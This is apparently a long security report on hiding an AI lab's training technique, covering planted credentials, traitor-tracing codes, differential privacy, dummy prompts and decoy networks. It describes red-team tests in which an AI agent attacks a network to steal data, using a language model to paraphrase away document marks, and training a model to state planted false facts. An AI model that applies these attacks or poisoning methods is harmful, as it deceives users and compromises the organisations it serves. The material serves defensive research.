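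Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos concluded the attackers had almost certainly taken real customers' requests too. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, removed three providers from its platform. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether these were the three that Dragos found had been hacked.

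Links are harder to interpret than keys. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said that its security monitoring had collected links from some requests and opened some of them automatically, but the company found no sign that prompts or replies had reached anyone else. An opened link therefore shows that some system processed the prompt, but it is far from proof of theft. Marlow's own agents would cause similar false alarms if they followed links while doing research.

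Dragos got better evidence from one link by disclosing only its first eight characters when it reported the link to the company involved. Twenty-four days after Dragos had sent the prompt, somebody posted the whole link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. KBY Technologies points out that whoever posted it must have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. Automatic scanning could explain a link being opened within seconds of the request, but it doesn't explain this case.

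A fake key also has to look like a real one. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes software that builds fake credentials around an organisation's own domain, project names and cloud region. On a believability scale from 0 to 1, its fakes averaged 0.78, compared with 0.58 for generic ones. The paper also reports a human acceptance rate of 100%, up from 6.2%, but no people took part. The score came from a formula that gives higher values to credentials containing the organisation's names, which the software adds. The idea is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

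### Why lists and keys suit the method

A stolen voter list is valuable because it is complete and exact, so the thief has to copy the entries unchanged, and a fictitious voter looks like any other. Suppose a copy contains 50 fictitious voters (Alberta's agency has not said how many it uses). A thief who deletes 90% of the list at random still has a 99.5% chance of leaving at least one. The inconvenience to honest users is also small, since a party wastes only a few letters on people who don't exist.

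Keys work for a similar reason. A thief must copy a key exactly, because one wrong character makes it useless, and must use it to find out whether it is worth anything.

Planted keys can miss the theft of research secrets, because someone who wants to know how Lantern works can read the recipe and ignore a key at the bottom of the page. Dragos caught people who wanted credentials, but anyone who wanted only the ideas in its prompts would not have set off an alarm. Marlow should plant keys beside its recipes to detect break-ins, but it shouldn't assume that nobody has read the recipes just because no alarm has gone off.

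### When recipients compare their copies

So far we have assumed that the leaker has only one copy. Two recipients can compare their copies, see where they differ, and combine them. Under Ryan's system, they could take the first two paragraphs from one copy and the last two from the other. The result would usually match nobody's copy, but about 7% of the time it would match that of an innocent third recipient.

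Codes that resist collusion rely on what Laarhoven and de Weger (2011), in *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, call the marking assumption. The assumption is that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ, because they can't tell a mark from ordinary text where the copies match.

Boneh and Shaw designed an early code of this kind in the 1990s. Here is an example for four Marlow engineers, in which every mark has two versions, 0 and 1.

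| | Group A marks | Group B marks | Group C marks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Engineer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Engineer 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each group contains many marks, and Marlow scatters them through the document in a secret order. Suppose engineers 1 and 3 collude. Engineer 1's copy has 1s throughout groups A and B, and engineer 3's has 0s, so they can't tell the two groups apart. Whatever they do, about the same share of 1s will end up in each. Suppose instead that a leaked copy has 1s in 30% of group A and 80% of group B. Only someone with engineer 2's copy could have told those groups apart, because it is the only copy that differs between them. Engineer 1 must also have helped, because nobody else has any 1s in group A.

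This code becomes very long for a large staff. Gábor Tardos's *Optimal probabilistic fingerprint codes* (2003) cut the length to roughly its square root by using random marks. Laarhoven and de Weger analyse a version that works as follows.

1. For each mark, Marlow secretly chooses a probability p, usually close to 0 or 1.
2. Each recipient gets version 1 with probability p, and otherwise gets version 0.
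3. When a copy leaks, Marlow gives every recipient a score. Matching the leaked copy at a mark adds points, and differing from it subtracts them. Rare versions count for more. If p is 0.1, having the same 1 as the leaked copy adds 3 points, but having the same 0 adds only a third of a point.
4. Marlow accuses anyone whose total passes a threshold.

An innocent person's score averages zero, because their marks have no connection with the leaked copy. The colluders made the leaked copy from their own copies, so at least one of them will very probably score above the threshold.

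The number of marks needed is

constant × c² × ln(n/ε),

where c is the largest number of colluders Marlow wants to withstand, n is the number of recipients and ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent. For three colluders among 100 staff and a 1% chance of error, c² is 9 and the logarithm is 9.21.

| Constant | Number of colluders the proof covers | Marks needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
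| 100 (Tardos's original) | Two or more | 8,300 |
| 23.79 | Two or more | 2,000 |
| 4.93 | Very large groups only | 410 |

Rounding the logarithm up to 10 gives 9,000 marks for the original code. Marlow shouldn't rely on 410, because the proof for that figure doesn't cover a group of three. The true requirement may still be well below 2,000. With 2,000 marks, the threshold is about 223 points and an innocent person's score has a standard deviation of about 45, so passing it by chance should be much rarer than the 1% Marlow was prepared to accept. Laarhoven and de Weger also mention codes with a constant below 5 for some small groups.

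The code's length grows much faster with the number of colluders than with the number of staff. Planning for six colluders instead of three takes four times as many marks, while going from 100 staff to 10,000 takes only 50% more. Laarhoven and de Weger (2013) explain in *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* that with even two colluders, some chance of error remains however long the code is.

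Most research documents are too short for such a code. If a writer can fit in one harmless mark every 20 words, 2,000 marks need 40,000 words. A page of the Lantern recipe might hold 20 marks, enough to identify a lone leaker but far too few if three recipients collude. A voter list is long enough, since 2,000 fictitious names would lengthen Alberta's by less than 0.1%. Marlow's large code files and datasets might be long enough too.

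An AI assistant can also mix copies by accident. If it reads the schedule with one engineer's permissions and later with another's, its shared memory may hold two marked versions, and its next answer could contain pieces of both. Marlow should therefore give each agent its own marked copy, preferably a new one for every session, so that a leak through the agent doesn't point to an engineer.

### What survives when a model restates the page

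An engineer with a single copy can defeat most of these codes by asking a language model to rewrite the page. This breaks the marking assumption, because the rewrite can change marks that nobody has found.

Bell's *Digital Whistleblowing in Restricted Environments* lists simple ways that organisations mark copies, such as swapping synonyms, reordering phrases, varying fonts and spacing, and slightly altering numbers in spreadsheets. Some of these marks survive even when somebody quotes the document on paper. The table shows what would probably happen to different marks in the Lantern instruction "Switch on the penalty and load the hard text 40% of the way through."

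| Type of mark | Example | After a close paraphrase | After a one-sentence summary | Effect on an honest engineer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | Slightly wider spacing | Lost | Lost | None |
| Wording | "Turn on" for "switch on" | Usually lost | Lost | None |
| Small change to a number | 41% | Usually survives | Probably becomes "about 40%" | Slight |
| Large change to a number | 55% | Survives | Survives | Spoils training runs |
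| False claim | Load the hard text first and add the penalty later | Survives | Usually survives | Removes Lantern's benefit |

Some evidence suggests that a mark in the wording can survive paraphrasing in long texts. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) studied a watermark that slightly shifts a model's choice of words. After people had thoroughly paraphrased the text, a detector could still find the watermark, but it needed an average of 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words. Paraphrases tend to keep short runs of the original words. However, that watermark only had to show that a model had written the text, and identifying one recipient among 100 takes more information. A leaker could also explain Lantern in forty words, and current models are very good at rewording ideas.

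A good paraphrase keeps only what readers need, so a mark will reliably survive paraphrasing only if readers need it. If such a mark is false, it will mislead Marlow's own staff.

Suppose Marlow marks seven claims, each with one true and one false version, to tell 100 engineers apart. The average engineer would read 3.5 false claims, and only one of the 128 possible combinations would be entirely true. If two engineers discussed the recipe, their copies would differ on about half of the marked claims, so they would waste some time but soon discover the trap. If the leaked summary included only two of the marked claims, Marlow would have about 25 suspects.

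Marking copies does less harm when the altered detail is one that the leaker's audience wants but few colleagues depend on. In 2023 Apple reportedly dismissed an employee after sending staff different combinations of software release dates. A rumour about a release is of little use without the date, so the mark survived when the rumour was repeated. A wrong date inconveniences the colleagues who receive it but does much less damage than a wrong training recipe.

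Marlow could also vary its documents without saying anything false. One engineer's page could illustrate the schedule with run 112 and another's with run 131, if both runs are real. Some settings work equally well across a range, so Marlow could tell one engineer to phase in the penalty over 400 steps and another over 600. If a competitor later published code with a 600-step phase-in, Marlow would have a useful lead. A summary would probably leave such details out, and a competitor who tuned the settings would change them. Marlow should use true variations like these in technical documents, even though a careful leaker can remove them.

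### From a marked copy to a person

A match between a leaked copy and Marlow's list shows whose copy leaked, but not who leaked it. The engineer who received that copy may have leaked it, but a thief may have broken into their laptop, or a colleague may have photographed their screen. An engineer who wants to leak and knows about the marks has a good reason to use somebody else's copy.

Whoever keeps the list could frame anyone on it. Bell mentions "asymmetric" schemes that separate making the marks from tracing them, partly to answer doubts about whether marks are valid legal evidence. Marlow could more simply leave a sealed copy of the list with an outside lawyer before sending out the documents. This would prevent anyone from altering the list after a leak, but the person who made it could still leak a colleague's version. Marlow should therefore also split the work so that nobody has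 both the list and the marked documents.

Marlow should first check that the leaked document is real. In July 2026, Elections Alberta (2026) warned about a website that imitated its own and displayed invented voters and addresses, with no data from the real list. A competitor or prankster could publish a fake Lantern recipe in the same way, and the damage would then come from the search for a leaker who doesn't exist.

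The risk of making a false accusation also grows with each leak traced. If Marlow accepts a 1% chance of accusing someone innocent each time and traces 20 leaks, it has an 18% chance of making at least one false accusation. The 1% covers only coincidences in the marks, not cases where an innocent person's copy leaked through a stolen laptop or a shared screen.

For these reasons, Marlow should use a match to decide where to look next. Before accusing anyone, it can check who opened the file and when, check whether an agent had access, and hear the engineer's explanation. Similarly, if staff at Alberta's agency find a fictitious voter on a petition, they examine the petition more closely. Rejecting it automatically would let an opponent sabotage a petition by signing it with one of the fictitious names.

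### People who leak for good reasons

Marks expose whistleblowers as easily as thieves. An engineer who gives a regulator proof that Marlow falsified a safety test will usually have to hand over a document, which may carry the engineer's mark. Bell argues that an organisation can benefit from this either by announcing that it marks documents, which discourages people from coming forward, or by marking them secretly and punishing anyone who comes forward. Bell cites a 2002 Ernst & Young survey in which 39% of respondents said they would be more likely to report fraud if they could stay anonymous.

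A whistleblower needs less skill than someone selling secrets, because they can often choose which documents to hand over. Instead of removing marks, they can find out which files are marked and leave those out. Bell shows that people can use the ZIP compression on an ordinary office computer to check indirectly whether two copies are identical. But this requires a colleague with a second copy, and asking for it can be risky. Leaving out marked files also fails if every copy of the important document is marked.

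Marlow can limit the harm by leaving some documents unmarked. Safety test results, incident reports and complaints reveal little about how Lantern works, and they are the documents a whistleblower is most likely to need. For marked documents, Marlow could let staff send concerns to an outside evaluator who can request an unmarked copy directly. Somebody outside the Lantern team should keep the list of who received which copy, and should have to establish that a leak was not a protected disclosure before looking up a name. Some staff won't trust that person, and Marlow has no way to count the reports they decide not to make.

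## Adding noise with methods from privacy research

Decoys and many marked copies put false statements in front of Marlow's own staff. Marlow could instead add small random errors to true figures before releasing them. Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they try to publish useful totals without exposing any one person's answers. Privacy researchers have developed methods for this, and the best ones have mathematical guarantees that hold however clever the reader is. Such a guarantee would be useful against a strong AI model, provided it covered the secret Marlow needs to protect.

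### Hiding one record among k

A method from the 1990s, k-anonymity, requires every row in a published table to match at least k − 1 other rows in its identifying details. Suppose Marlow gives its budget staff a log of training runs. It replaces exact dates and team names with months and departments until every run matches at least four others, so k is 5. A reader who knows that the language department did a particular run in March can't tell which of the five or more matching rows it is.

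A reader can sometimes learn about a run without knowing which of five rows describes it. If all five rows show extra memory use, the run must have used extra memory. Background knowledge can help when only four rows show it. If the reader remembers that a routine test in March needed no extra memory, and the fifth row is that test, the reader knows that each of the other four runs used extra memory.

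GooPIR, a tool for private web searching, offers a similar guarantee. It joins a real search to several fake ones with the word "OR", so someone who knows nothing about the user has a one-in-eight chance of picking the real search from among seven fakes. *SimAttack* (2016) describes an attack that compares each search with the user's earlier ones. It found the real search 50.6% of the time, and 19.3% of the time with only 5% of the user's search history. A one-in-k guarantee therefore weakens as the reader knows more, and Marlow has no way to measure what the reader knows.

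### Rebuilding a database from its totals

Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* that publishing enough totals from a dataset can expose its rows, even if the rows themselves are withheld. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) explain the proof in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*.

Suppose Marlow has 100 training runs and wants to hide which of them used Lantern. The reader knows everything else about each run, such as its date and model size. A dashboard gives the number of Lantern runs in any group the reader chooses, with an error of up to 5.

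1. The reader asks about every possible group of runs.
2. The reader looks for a list of guesses, marking each run as "Lantern" or "not Lantern", that agrees with every answer to within 5.
3. Suppose a list misses 11 of the Lantern runs. One question covered exactly those 11. The list predicts an answer of 0, but the dashboard gave at least 6, so the reader rejects the list.
4. The same argument rules out any list that wrongly marks 11 other runs as Lantern.

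Any list that survives has at most 10 errors in each direction, so it is correct for at least 80 of the 100 runs.

Nobody could ask about every group, because 100 runs have 2¹⁰⁰ of them, but Dinur and Nissim also found a practical attack. It uses a number of random questions roughly proportional to the number of runs, and a standard optimisation method then finds the list quickly. The attack requires errors well below the square root of the number of runs. For 10,000 runs the square root is 100, so a dashboard with errors of a few runs would be highly vulnerable.

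Such attacks also work in practice. Some of the post's writers used them to recover data from Diffix, a commercial system built to prevent such attacks. Cohen and colleagues also describe a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018, which led the Bureau to adopt stronger protection for its 2020 census.

A list of Lantern runs would not reveal how Lantern works, but it would make that much easier to work out. Someone with the list could compare those runs with the others and look for what changes at the 40% mark. An AI agent with access to a flexible dashboard could run thousands of queries in an afternoon.

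### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a release can reveal about any one record. Let M be a method that adds random noise, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible outputs. M is differentially private if, for every such choice,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller value of the number ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. The factor L from the earlier decoy calculations, by which the release can favour one possibility over another, is at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1, this limit is 1.105, so a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the data includes a certain run can become at most 52.5% sure. This holds even if the reader knows every other record and has unlimited computing power.

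The simplest way to achieve this for a number is the Laplace mechanism, which adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and equal tails. The scale of the noise is the sensitivity (the most that one record can change the figure) divided by ε. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale.

Suppose a dashboard shows how many runs needed extra memory last month. One run changes the count by at most 1, so the sensitivity is 1. With ε at 0.1, the noise has a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of 14.1. If the true count is 640, the dashboard might show 651, which is accurate enough for planning, but the same noise would make the figure useless if the true count were 3.

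The protection weakens if the dashboard draws fresh noise each time somebody opens the page, because a reader can open it 100 times and take the average. The standard deviation then falls to 1.41. The epsilons of separate releases add up, so the total reaches 10, and the limit on L rises from 1.105 to about 22,000. Marlow can prevent this by drawing the noise once and storing the result, because reading the same noisy number again reveals nothing new.

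This adding up, which researchers call composition, gives Marlow a limit on mosaic inference from the charts without guessing how the reader will reason. If one run appears in ten charts with an ε of 0.1 each, the total for that run is at most 1, however the reader combines the charts. But somebody has to keep a single account for all the compartments, and the limit doesn't cover anything Marlow releases without noise.

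### Why a technique shows through the noise

Differential privacy is unsuited to hiding Lantern. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) describes the aim as letting an analyst learn about a whole population while protecting the individuals in it. For example, a medical researcher should be able to learn that a drug works without learning who took it. Lantern is a pattern across many runs, so it resembles the drug's effect more than a patient's record, and differential privacy is designed to preserve such patterns.

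If Lantern adds 200 runs to the count of those that needed extra memory, the guarantee weakens from an ε of 0.1 for one run to 20 for the group, and the limit on L becomes about 485 million. If the reader knows how many other runs to expect, the evidence reaches this limit whenever the Laplace noise is positive, which is half the time. A difference of 200 is easy to see through noise with a standard deviation of 14.

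Marlow could protect all 200 runs together by setting the sensitivity to 200. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 2,800, compared with a count of 640. This would hide Lantern, but it would also make the count useless.

### Choosing which facts to hide

Pufferfish is a more general framework that lets the owner of the data decide what counts as secret. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes the framework's three parts.

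| Part of the framework | What Marlow might choose |
| --- | --- |
| Secrets | "The model used Lantern" and "The model used the ordinary method" |
| Pairs of secrets that the reader must not be able to tell apart | Those two statements |
| Probability distributions that could have produced the data | What training scores usually look like under each method |

For each pair of secrets, s₁ and s₂, and each distribution θ, every possible output w must satisfy

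Pr[M(X) = w | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) = w | s₂, θ],

and the same with s₁ and s₂ swapped. Here X is the data, which is itself random. Ordinary differential privacy is a special case, as *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains, with neighbouring datasets as the pairs and no assumptions about how the data arose.

*Attribute Privacy* (2020) applies the framework to properties of a whole dataset. It distinguishes between hiding a property of one dataset and hiding the process that produced the data. Marlow needs to hide the process, because Lantern will also affect next month's runs.

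Chen and Ohrimenko (2022) developed practical methods for this in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* and mention trade secrets as one use. Their basic method finds the average output under each of the two possibilities, then divides the gap between the averages by ε to get the scale of the Laplace noise. It assumes that the two distributions differ only in position.

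Suppose a Marlow model scores an average of 62 halfway through training with Lantern and 66 without it, a gap of 4 points. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.7 points and L is at most 2.7. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is 57 points, which makes no sense for a score out of 100.

Chen and Ohrimenko tested several versions on US census records from 1994. They released five statistics about groups of 100 people, including average age and the number of women, and tried to hide whether 45% or 55% of the group earned more than $50,000. Without protection, an attack guessed correctly 75% of the time. At ε = 0.1, their methods reduced this to nearly 50%, the rate expected from random guessing.

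| Method | Combined error in the five statistics at ε = 1 | At ε = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differential privacy for the whole group | 1,540 | 7,395 |
| Noise based on the gap between averages | 35 | 177 |
| The same, with extra assumptions about the data | 13 | 70 |

The improvement over group differential privacy is large, but an error of 70 is still enormous when the counts can't exceed 100. The error would roughly double at ε = 0.1, where the attack failed. The experiment is better evidence that noise can hide a property than that the statistics remain useful afterwards.

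The extra assumptions in the last row could help Marlow. One is that the secret shifts the statistics in a known direction, so Marlow needs to add noise only in that direction. If Lantern raises late memory use and lowers the midway score, Marlow could leave unrelated figures unchanged.

Ordinary variation also provides some cover. With bell-shaped data, an ε of 1 and a δ (a small allowance for failure) of 0.001, Marlow can release a figure without noise if the gap is less than about a quarter of the figure's natural standard deviation. Suppose memory use in ordinary runs has a standard deviation of 10 gigabytes and Lantern adds 2. One run's figure is safe to release because the gap is a fifth of the standard deviation. Averaging 25 runs cuts the standard deviation to 2 gigabytes, the same size as the gap, so the average is not safe to release without noise.

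These guarantees depend on Marlow describing the possibilities correctly. If the true probabilities differ from the assumed ones by up to a factor of 1.65, an ε of 1 becomes 2, and larger errors raise it further. *On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021), which applies Pufferfish inside an organisation, points out that an expert in the subject can choose the secrets without being an expert in privacy. At Marlow, that expert would need to know how Lantern affects every compartment's figures, which would make them as attractive a target as the person who maintains the coherent decoys.

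Pufferfish guarantees don't automatically add up over several releases either. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) addresses this problem. Marlow would have to choose its methods carefully to keep the simple accounting of privacy loss that made differential privacy attractive against mosaic inference.

### Fake searches and dummy prompts

Marlow's staff and agents also reveal information by asking questions. An outside search or AI company that receives fifty questions about ordering training data can guess what Marlow is working on. Marlow could hide the real questions among fake ones.

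TrackMeNot, a Firefox extension, adds noise to a user's web searches. It starts by searching for phrases from news feeds and gradually replaces them with words from the user's search results. It sometimes clicks on results or sends several related searches in quick succession, as a person would.

Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation* by replaying one month of real searches by 60 people while the tool added fakes. Ordinary machine-learning classifiers, trained on each person's previous two months of searches and a separate sample of fakes, identified 48.88% of the real searches and mistook only 0.02% of the fakes for real ones. A real search was therefore about 2,400 times as likely as a fake to be flagged as real.

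Fakes can still outnumber real searches by so much that the classifier mistakes some for real ones. At ten fakes an hour, a month contains 7,200, and the classifier would wrongly flag one or two as real. If the user made 30 real searches that month, the classifier would find about 15. The attacker's list would miss about half of the real searches, but about nine in ten of its entries would be real.

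Peddinti and Saxena varied the rate of fake searches for one user, and sending more didn't help. The most reliable classifier found 56.25% of that person's searches whether TrackMeNot sent ten fakes an hour or ten a minute. The attack did need the user's own search history, and in a small test with somebody else's, it found none of the real searches. The attack in *SimAttack* found 45.3% of real searches when the attacker knew which news feeds supplied the fakes, and 36.8% otherwise.

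Language models can write better fakes. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the opening of a prompt, with a little noise added, and uses a small language model to write several alternative endings. The user's computer adds noise to all the endings, shuffles them and sends them to the AI company. It keeps only the answer to the real prompt, much as the receiver in Rivest's system discards the chaff. The researchers tried to pick out the real prompt from among 9, 19 or 29 dummies by measuring how natural each prompt looked.

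| How the dummies were made | Real prompt found, film reviews | Real prompt found, Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random words or word fragments | 98% | 75% |
| Text sampled at random | 36% | 29% |
| Endings written to follow the real opening | 14% | 12% |

Guessing would succeed about 6% of the time on average. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did better than guessing even against the best dummies. With 30 prompts to choose from, it picked the real one about 10% of the time, three times the rate of chance. Liu and colleagues studied only single prompts, and current models would probably do better, especially if they had seen a series of related prompts. Dummies also protect only the ending of a prompt, not its opening.

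An AI agent that researches a subject on the web leaves a much longer trail. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) that such agents visit 70 to 140 websites for each request. Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider, can often work out the request from the names of the sites, even when the contents are encrypted.

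Running decoy requests alongside the real one made the attacker's guesses less accurate. A language model scored how closely the guess matched the real request, and the score fell from 0.415 without decoys to 0.190 with one and 0.175 with five. The score for whether the guess captured the request's purpose fell less, from 0.770 to 0.565 with five decoys. Five decoys require roughly six times as much browsing, and the later ones add little protection in return.

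Reducing the agent's browsing looks more promising. When Jeong and colleagues limited the trail to a tenth of the sites, the judge's score fell to 0.225, while the rated quality of the agent's reports barely changed. Marlow should probably have its agents use a local copy of the research literature and visit fewer websites before paying for decoy traffic.

### False facts inside a model

An AI model can reveal secrets that were in its training data. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts false facts in the model, rather than in a database as AURA does. The tool replaces a person's real birthday, email address or home address with a false one.

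Whiteout first chooses a believable false value, such as an address that doesn't exist. The model then writes about ten sentences that state this value in different ways, and the owner trains the model a little further on them. On GPT-4o-mini, protecting one fact and checking the result cost about 14 cents.

Ha and colleagues tested seven models, and none revealed a protected fact in response to direct or indirect questions. They then attacked three small models, with three to four billion parameters each, in ten ways. Every attack had a success rate of 0%. These were some of the stronger ones:

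| What the attacker did | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Told the model that its answer was false and asked for another, ten times | It usually ran out of new answers without giving the real one |
| Supplied part of the fact, such as the year of birth | It didn't complete the rest |
| Compressed the model, which can undo other methods of removing facts | The real fact did not return |
| Retrained the model on four of the five protected facts | The fifth stayed hidden |
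| Tried to reverse the training, using the exact false sentences and settings | The model produced gibberish |

These results are impressive, particularly because the last attacker knew exactly how Whiteout worked. A reader who realises the model is giving a false birthday still cannot work out the real one.

A birthday is unusually easy to protect in this way because it doesn't follow from other facts. Ha and colleagues assume that the real fact is no longer available online, and they exclude attackers who use related facts, such as asking for a neighbour's address. Most of what a reader would try against Lantern falls under those exclusions. For example, if Marlow trained its internal assistant to give the starting point as 55%, a reader might still learn from it that operators save a backup at 40%.

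Whiteout has no keyed filter, so the altered model gives honest engineers the false answer too. Marlow would need to keep an unaltered model for the Lantern team, and anyone who stole that model would get the real fact. The method would suit isolated details, such as the supplier behind a codename, better than the workings of a technique.

This method could also be misused. Ha and colleagues used five false samples per fact to make two models give a false address for the White House and date the start of the First World War to 1873 instead of 1914. They recommend that companies check who is asking for a change and block attempts to alter public facts. Marlow should likewise restrict who can train its shared assistant, since a saboteur could use the same method to alter real research results.

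### Which of Marlow's outputs can use noise?

| Output | What noise can protect | What noise would spoil | Better choice for hiding Lantern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage logs | Whether one engineer or run is in a large total | Small counts and the tracing of faults | Release monthly totals and restrict the rows |
| Dashboards | Individual runs, if the noise stays fixed | Live warnings that a run is failing | Remove revealing charts and limit filtering |
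| Benchmark scores | Small differences between models | Comparisons between similar methods | Give exact scores only to people who need them |
| Method notes | Almost nothing | The instructions | Restrict or encrypt the notes |

Usage logs are the best candidate for added noise. Finance staff need to know that the company used about 640 large-memory runs, but not which engineer started each one. Marlow could add noise to the monthly totals and keep the exact rows for the people who repair the machines. This would hide a single secret experiment quite well, but a month with 200 Lantern runs would still stand out.

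Dashboards are harder to protect because people need them to be current and like to filter them. Each new filter adds another query of the kind Dinur and Nissim's attack uses. Marlow could offer a fixed set of monthly charts with stored noise and keep the live version inside the compartment. Noise big enough to hide the dip after 40% would also hide a real fault that looked similar.

Adding enough noise to benchmark scores to hide Lantern's effect also hides ordinary progress. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, a researcher would need about 256 separate noisy releases of each score to be reasonably confident of detecting a one-point improvement. That many releases would also let a reader average out the noise and see Lantern's effect.

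Noise suits method notes least, because the engineer needs more precision than the thief does. If Marlow adds noise with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points to Lantern's starting point, an engineer could easily read 26% or 54% and ruin a training run. A thief who reads the same number still learns that something starts partway through training, and can try a few nearby values.

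## Testing whether a strong reader sees through the deception

A decoy's value depends heavily on L, the factor by which a reader's evidence favours the real item. For research secrets, L has so far been mostly a guess. Experiments with live readers can replace some of the guessing, but most come from computer security, where the decoys are fake machines, passwords and web pages, and the readers are people or AI agents trying to break in.

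### Professional hackers on a half-fake network

*The Tularosa Study* (2019) describes the design of an experiment on cyber deception, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses whether the deception worked. The researchers recruited 139 red-teamers, who attack networks professionally to find their weaknesses, and gave each a day to explore an identical copy of a simulated company network. After exclusions, the analysis covers 123 people.

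Some participants faced 50 real machines, and others faced the same 50 plus 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but resisted every attack. Separately, the researchers told about half of all participants that there might be deception on the network, without saying what kind. One group therefore received this warning even though its network had no decoys.

| Group | People | Successful attacks each person reported | Detected attacks per person on real machines through one well-known Windows flaw |
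| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

People made the least progress when they faced decoys and had been warned that deception was possible. The warning had no statistically significant effect without decoys. Even so, some people who were warned but faced no decoys blamed deception for their failures, and one reported spending most of the day on false trails.

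Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," they reported, meaning a fake system that exists to attract attackers. The others seem to have chosen targets almost at random. Half of the machines were decoys, and 52% of the commands that named a machine named a decoy. That suggests an L close to 1, although people who kept repeating a failed attack on one decoy would have raised the figure.

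The results mostly point the same way, but several are individually weak. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues made many comparisons and left out the non-significant ones to save space, so a few of the marginal results may be due to chance. In their discussion, they also describe the fall in stolen files as significant, but the number of people who stole valuable files fell from 13 to six with a p-value of 0.055, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The time limit also matters, because more than half of the red-teamers said a typical job lasts a week or longer, and someone with Marlow's stolen files could study them for months.

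*The Moonraker Study* (2020) reports a similar effect from deception on individual computers. The deception stopped people from completing a particular data theft and left them more confused and surprised.

### What a warning changes

In October 2019 the software company SAP ran a month-long hacking competition for its staff. Sahin, Hebert and Santana de Oliveira, in *Lessons Learned from SunDEW*, describe a challenge in which the organisers warned everyone about hidden traps. Anyone who touched a trap was moved without notice to a copy of the application where the prize was worth half as many points.

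Of the 98 people who tried the challenge, 51% set off at least one trap. Twenty-eight people reached a real or fake prize, and 19 of them had set off a trap on the way. But 25 of the 28 said they had never been on a fake server, so at least 16 of the 19 hadn't noticed being switched to one.

The warning still led about 85% of the 28 to change their behaviour, most often by avoiding automated guessing, and 60% had trouble finding a way round the deception. Sahin and colleagues also compared the challenge with another that carried no warning. Among the 76 people who attempted both, the traps common to the two challenges caught 18% with the warning and 37% without it. The challenges differed in other ways, so the warning may not explain the whole gap.

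The warning seems to have made deception more effective in the Tularosa experiment and less effective at SAP, though the two teams measured different things. In Tularosa, people with a warning made less progress overall, but only 11 of them tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of those without a warning. A warning can therefore slow attackers down and keep them away from the traps. Marlow probably loses little by announcing that some of its recipes are false, because the false recipes are meant to waste a reader's time. It should not reveal which keys or training settings raise an alarm.

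The SAP traps also varied widely in how suspicious they looked. Among the 28, 61% suspected a planted setting for the user's role, and 14% interacted with it. Only 7% suspected a patient number that the application used, and 61% interacted with it. A decoy that the system uses is harder to dismiss. The better decoy page for Lantern has a similar advantage, because it explains things that other teams can see.

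An earlier experiment by Shabtai and colleagues, which Sahin and colleagues describe, is closer to Marlow's problem because its decoys were records. People playing bank employees could earn a higher commission by approving loans improperly, but some of the loans were fakes that would expose them. Half of the people knew about the fakes, and this made no significant difference to how often they cheated. The fakes may have been too realistic to avoid, or the penalty too small to matter, since anyone caught lost only a bonus.

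### AI agents against fake networks

Tests on people may be a poor guide to AI agents, which don't get tired or embarrassed and can read far more. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed honeypots that use language models and found a "data desert". Most evaluations relied on crude automated attacks or small user tests, although the reviewers thought capable AI agents were the most suitable opponents for these systems.

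In *Perry*, Singer, Saquib and colleagues (2025) reported an early test of decoys against an AI attacker. They ran an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, ten times on a network without decoys and ten times with each of three decoy arrangements. The agent stole data in two of the ten runs without decoys and in none of the 30 runs with them.

The difference between two out of ten and none out of ten is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.47, so a gap this large would appear nearly half the time by chance. Combining all 30 decoy runs lowers the p-value only to 0.06. The agent's behaviour is better evidence, because the agent spent about 90% of its commands on decoys when they were present.

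Singer and colleagues also tested scripted attackers. A layered arrangement of decoys delayed one attacker by 49%, but delayed another, which already knew the network's layout, by only 2.5% on average. This should worry Marlow, because a competitor who knows the research field well may likewise go straight to the plausible recipes.

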